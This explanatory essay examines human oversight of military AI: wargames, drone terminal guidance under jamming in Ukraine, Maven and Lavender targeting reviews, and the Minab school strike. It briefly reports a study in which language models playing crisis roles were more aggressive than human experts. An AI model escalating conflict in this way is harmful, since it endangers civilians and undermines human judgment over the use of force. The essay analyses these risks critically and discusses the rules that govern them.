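A single wargame can show how something might happen, but not how often. If a crisis escalates in the only game anyone plays, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of escalation runs from 2.5% to 100%. There was also no comparison game in which the same players faced the same crisis but every shot needed approval. The players knew that nobody would die. Because the weapons were imaginary, the game also depended on its designers' assumptions about how they would behave.

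In a later and much larger study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by Max Lamparth and colleagues, 214 national security experts played through a fictional US-China crisis, and language models then played the same roles. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices significantly. The study again compares people with machines rather than different amounts of oversight, but it gives some reason to worry about leaving such decisions to the models tested.

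A proper test would need many games. If the true chance of escalation were 30% when people must approve each attack and 50% when they don't have to, researchers would need to run about 93 games under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations could assemble enough generals and diplomats for that.

AI might make it affordable to test approval rules in wargames. An Air Force official said on 30 November 2026 that AI would transform military wargames (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). If AI systems also play the human roles, researchers could repeat a crisis hundreds of times and change only the approval rule. They would first have to show that those systems approve and refuse attacks as real commanders do, and the differences that Lamparth and colleagues found suggest that this will be difficult.

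## Attack drones and target selection in recent wars

Armies in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have used AI on a larger scale than any trial has. They have used it for two jobs that people often conflate when they argue about "autonomous weapons": steering a weapon to a target that a person has already chosen, and helping to choose the target. An army that uses AI only for steering still has a person decide whom to attack.

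### Steering through jamming

Both sides in Ukraine fly huge numbers of small first-person-view drones. The pilot watches video from the drone's camera and usually crashes the drone and its explosives into the target. Because the pilot has to steer constantly, one pilot can fly only one drone at a time.

The radio link between pilot and drone is the weak point. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by broadcasting strong radio noise on the drone's frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment by blocking signals within about 200 to 300 metres. The pilot therefore tends to lose control of the drone in the last few seconds, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers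 sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones. Even a working link may have a delay of two or three seconds, in which a lorry at 50 km/h moves 28 to 42 metres.

Several Ukrainian companies sell guidance modules to solve this problem. One, from a firm called The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100 and consists of a camera and a small computer. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and flips a switch. The software then draws a red square around the target, tracks it as it moves and flies the drone into it, all without needing a radio link.

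Suppose a drone flies at 100 km/h and the pilot locks it onto a truck 1 km away. The drone takes 36 seconds to get there. If a jammer covers the last 300 metres, the pilot can watch and intervene for the first 25 seconds, but the software flies alone for the last 11. If a bus pulls up beside the truck during those 11 seconds, nobody can call off the attack.

A person still approves every target, as with the homing missiles that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, but does so earlier. The pilot can no longer veto the attack at the last moment, though jamming would often have prevented that anyway.

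### Where the hit rates come from

Writers often repeat the claim that this guidance raises a drone's success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS published those figures because interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed they were correct. The figures are therefore informed opinion rather than measurements, and drone makers have a reason to be optimistic. CSIS also gives success rates for different pilots, which are a useful comparison. The last column below is one divided by the success rate.

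| Type of mission | Success rate | Drones needed per success |
|---|---|---|
| Most small, cheap drones | 10–15% | 7 to 10 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| With guidance for the last stretch | 70–80% | 1.3 to 1.4 |

Guidance would multiply a typical pilot's success rate by about six, but it would only nearly double the rate of a skilled pilot who already hits 40% of the time. Much of the benefit therefore comes from software replacing a rare skill. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

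The rates may also measure different things. A pilot can lock on only after the drone comes within sight of a target, and many drones crash or lose their signal before then. If half are lost before lock-on and guidance succeeds with 75% of the rest, 37.5% of all launches succeed. A "success" can also mean hitting a tank anywhere, which may disable it without destroying it.

Still, 37.5% would be two and a half times the 15% that ordinary pilots achieve at best. Where jamming is heavy, requiring a person to steer to the end wastes most of the drones, so the case for automating the final steering is strong even if the usual figures are far too high. But the comparison doesn't show whether a person should approve the target, because a person did so both with and without the guidance.

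### Fibre-optic drones and drones that choose

To counter jamming while keeping the pilot in control, both armies also fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Video and commands travel along the cable, where a radio jammer can't reach them, so the pilot can inspect the target until the moment of impact and steer away if it is the wrong one. But the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range, and can snag or break. Each drone also still needs a skilled pilot for the whole flight.

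The success of these drones suggests that ordinary pilots were failing under jamming because their commands didn't arrive, not because people decide too slowly. An army with plenty of good pilots could fix the link and keep full human control, but one that is short of pilots, as Ukraine's is, has more reason to use software.

Guidance modules were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, 0.5% of a total of nearly 2 million. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, Breaking Defense reported. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, still found both sides using limited functions such as target lock rather than full autonomy.

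The Fourth Law plans to go further. A pilot would launch the drone and mark a place on a map, and the drone would find a target there, bomb it and fly home without radio contact. The machine would then do both jobs, and the person would only set the area in advance.

A Ukrainian developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because soldiers camouflage them. When the software misses a tank, the army loses an opportunity, but if it mistakes a tractor for a tank, it could kill people with no pilot watching. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, by November 2026, activists said armies had in a few cases used drones that can strike independently but had not deployed them widely.

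### Maven and the 20-person targeting cell

Finding targets takes longer than steering a drone, and it used to need far more people. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military, combines images and reports from satellites, drones and other sources and highlights possible targets. Analysts examine them, and the system sends a request up the chain of command. The formal procedure involves heavy oversight, since commanders must approve the strike after the analysts' review.

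The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff.

Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps and its contractors and watched one exercise. The comparison is unequal because the 2003 cell chose targets in a war, while the exercises ended with shots at practice targets. It also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because before Maven, soldiers collected data, matched weapons to targets and sought permission largely by hand. A good shared database would have saved many of those 2,000 people some work. But even if the job really takes ten times as many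 people as it appears to, an army could do it with a tenth of the 2003 staff while a person approved every strike.

Oversight becomes difficult when the army uses the saving to choose more targets instead of employing fewer people. Army leaders hope Maven will help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. Twenty people sharing that work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision, while one commander who had to approve them all would have 3.6 seconds for each.

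Those seconds matter because people have been better than Maven at identifying objects. Maven was right about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The current software may well be better. But in the laboratory experiments, giving a person the final say helped most when the person was the better judge, and analysts lose that advantage if they have no time to look at the image.

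### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most disputed account of hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, an Israeli system, in *+972 Magazine*, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war the army let officers adopt its lists without having to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man (reproduced in Longreads, 2024).

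The officers also said that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. Ynetnews reported that this figure came from the army's own check of a random sample. The army checked whether the marked people belonged to armed groups. It didn't count family members or neighbours whom a strike might kill, so many civilians could die even if every marked person did belong to an armed group.

If a system marks 10,000 people and 10% are errors, 1,000 people are on the list by mistake. If a tenth of those are women, a reviewer who checks only that the target is male would remove 100 names and leave 900 errors. Checking the whole list takes about 56 hours of work at 20 seconds per name, and nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes per name. A state with 30 analysts available could do the longer check in about a week, so if the account is right, using the shorter one was a choice about priorities.

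The Israeli military denies most of this account. It told *The Guardian* that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and that its procedures require a separate assessment of likely civilian harm.

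The military and the officers contradict each other about what Lavender is, but less about how long people spent on a review. The military described its rules, while the officers described what they said people did. A directive can require an independent examination that an overworked analyst completes in 20 seconds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. The British think tank nevertheless judged that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

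### The school in Minab

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it helped identify points of interest and did not directly create targets.

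One of the strikes on the first day hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. Iranian state media reported 182 dead. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

Their accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The United States had listed the building as part of an Iranian naval site. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the computer systems didn't share it, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that the targeting software contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's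 *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. An official quoted by KEYT said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring military site had gone astray, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. The mission's findings are compatible with the officials' account, because forces can deliberately aim at a building while being wrong about what it is.

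None of these accounts shows that an AI model mistook a school for a naval base. If they are right, people made the original error and dismissed a software warning that the information was old, much as Citigroup's trader did. Adding another person to give final approval would have achieved little unless that person had known about the 2019 note.

The need for speed can't justify skipping the check on a target like this. Delay can lose a mobile missile launcher, which may drive away within minutes, but a building stays where it is. Officers had almost seven years after the analyst's note to look at this one again. Even on the first day, an extra ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours of work. Seven analysts on duty around the clock could have done that, though some cases would have needed longer.

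In 2025, the Pentagon had also ended a programme for reducing civilian harm. Officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that keeping it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and that it developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The military brought in more AI at around the same time as it removed people who might have caught the AI's mistakes, so we can't tell from this war how much harm each change did.

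### Earlier strikes with Maven

The same problem affects a longer record from Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, compared American operations there before and after Maven arrived in December 2017 and found no evidence that the software had reduced civilian harm. According to the headline, harm increased. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have raised the toll on its own. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms also remains secret.

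Shabibi's account of one strike is more informative about oversight. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim.

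If Barakat was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle and a person mistook it for a threat. Better detection gives a commander more things to judge, so poor judgment can lead to more wrongful attacks even when the software makes no errors.

### What counts as a better result

American forces using Maven did extremely well by the number of targets struck, but it is much harder to establish whether they did better for civilians. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without that check, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

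The war aims appeared unmet nearly nine months after the first strikes. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that he had few targets left on his list.

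That report points to a limit on what faster targeting can do. Suppose a country has 10,000 worthwhile targets. An air force that strikes 400 a day finishes in 25 days, and one that strikes 200 a day finishes in 50. Finishing sooner may save lives if the targets include missile launchers, but both forces hit the same 10,000 targets. If destroying them all doesn't make the enemy give in, doing it twice as fast won't either. The faster force may also feel pressure to fill its list with less important and less certain targets.

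The hyperwar writers could fairly answer that Iran is a poor test of their claim. They had in mind two forces of similar strength, where the quicker one could destroy the other before it reacted. The United States already had far more firepower than Iran, so it had less to gain from extra speed. Nobody knows how the war would have gone with slower targeting. Still, the war undermines the assumption that a side that always strikes targets faster than its enemy will win the war.

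Drone pilots in Ukraine have a more direct reason to value speed. CSIS notes that quick, accurate strikes give the enemy less time to find the pilots and shoot back. Making each pilot wait five minutes for a senior officer's approval could therefore get pilots killed, and the target would often have moved before the approval came.

### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main rules on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, mostly cover machines that select targets themselves. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", realistic testing, trained operators and controls that people can understand. Senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it. The directive exempts some weapons from that review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, as Aegis and Patriot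 do.

A drone that only follows a target the pilot has chosen would count as semi-autonomous and would normally not need the senior review either. The directive's 2012 version explicitly addressed jamming. An unmanned semi-autonomous weapon that lost contact with its operator was not allowed to pick a new target by itself. Ukraine's target-lock drones would comply with that rule, but The Fourth Law's planned drone would not.

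Maven is a tool for planning attacks rather than a weapon, and people approve the strikes, so the senior review doesn't obviously apply to it. The rules are therefore strictest where the machine makes the final selection and much less specific about how carefully people must examine a machine's suggestions. The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could change this. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, argues for a rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. This form of oversight would slow an army down only after something had gone badly wrong.

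Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that label in September 2026, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

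International rules are further off. In November 2026, countries at week-long UN talks in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting formal negotiations, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted those to begin in 2026. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to both American and Russian opposition. The talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement.

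The seven countries wanted rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. A treaty with such rules could ban a drone that searches for its own targets, but unless it defined control, it might still allow a person to approve a name on a list after 20 seconds.
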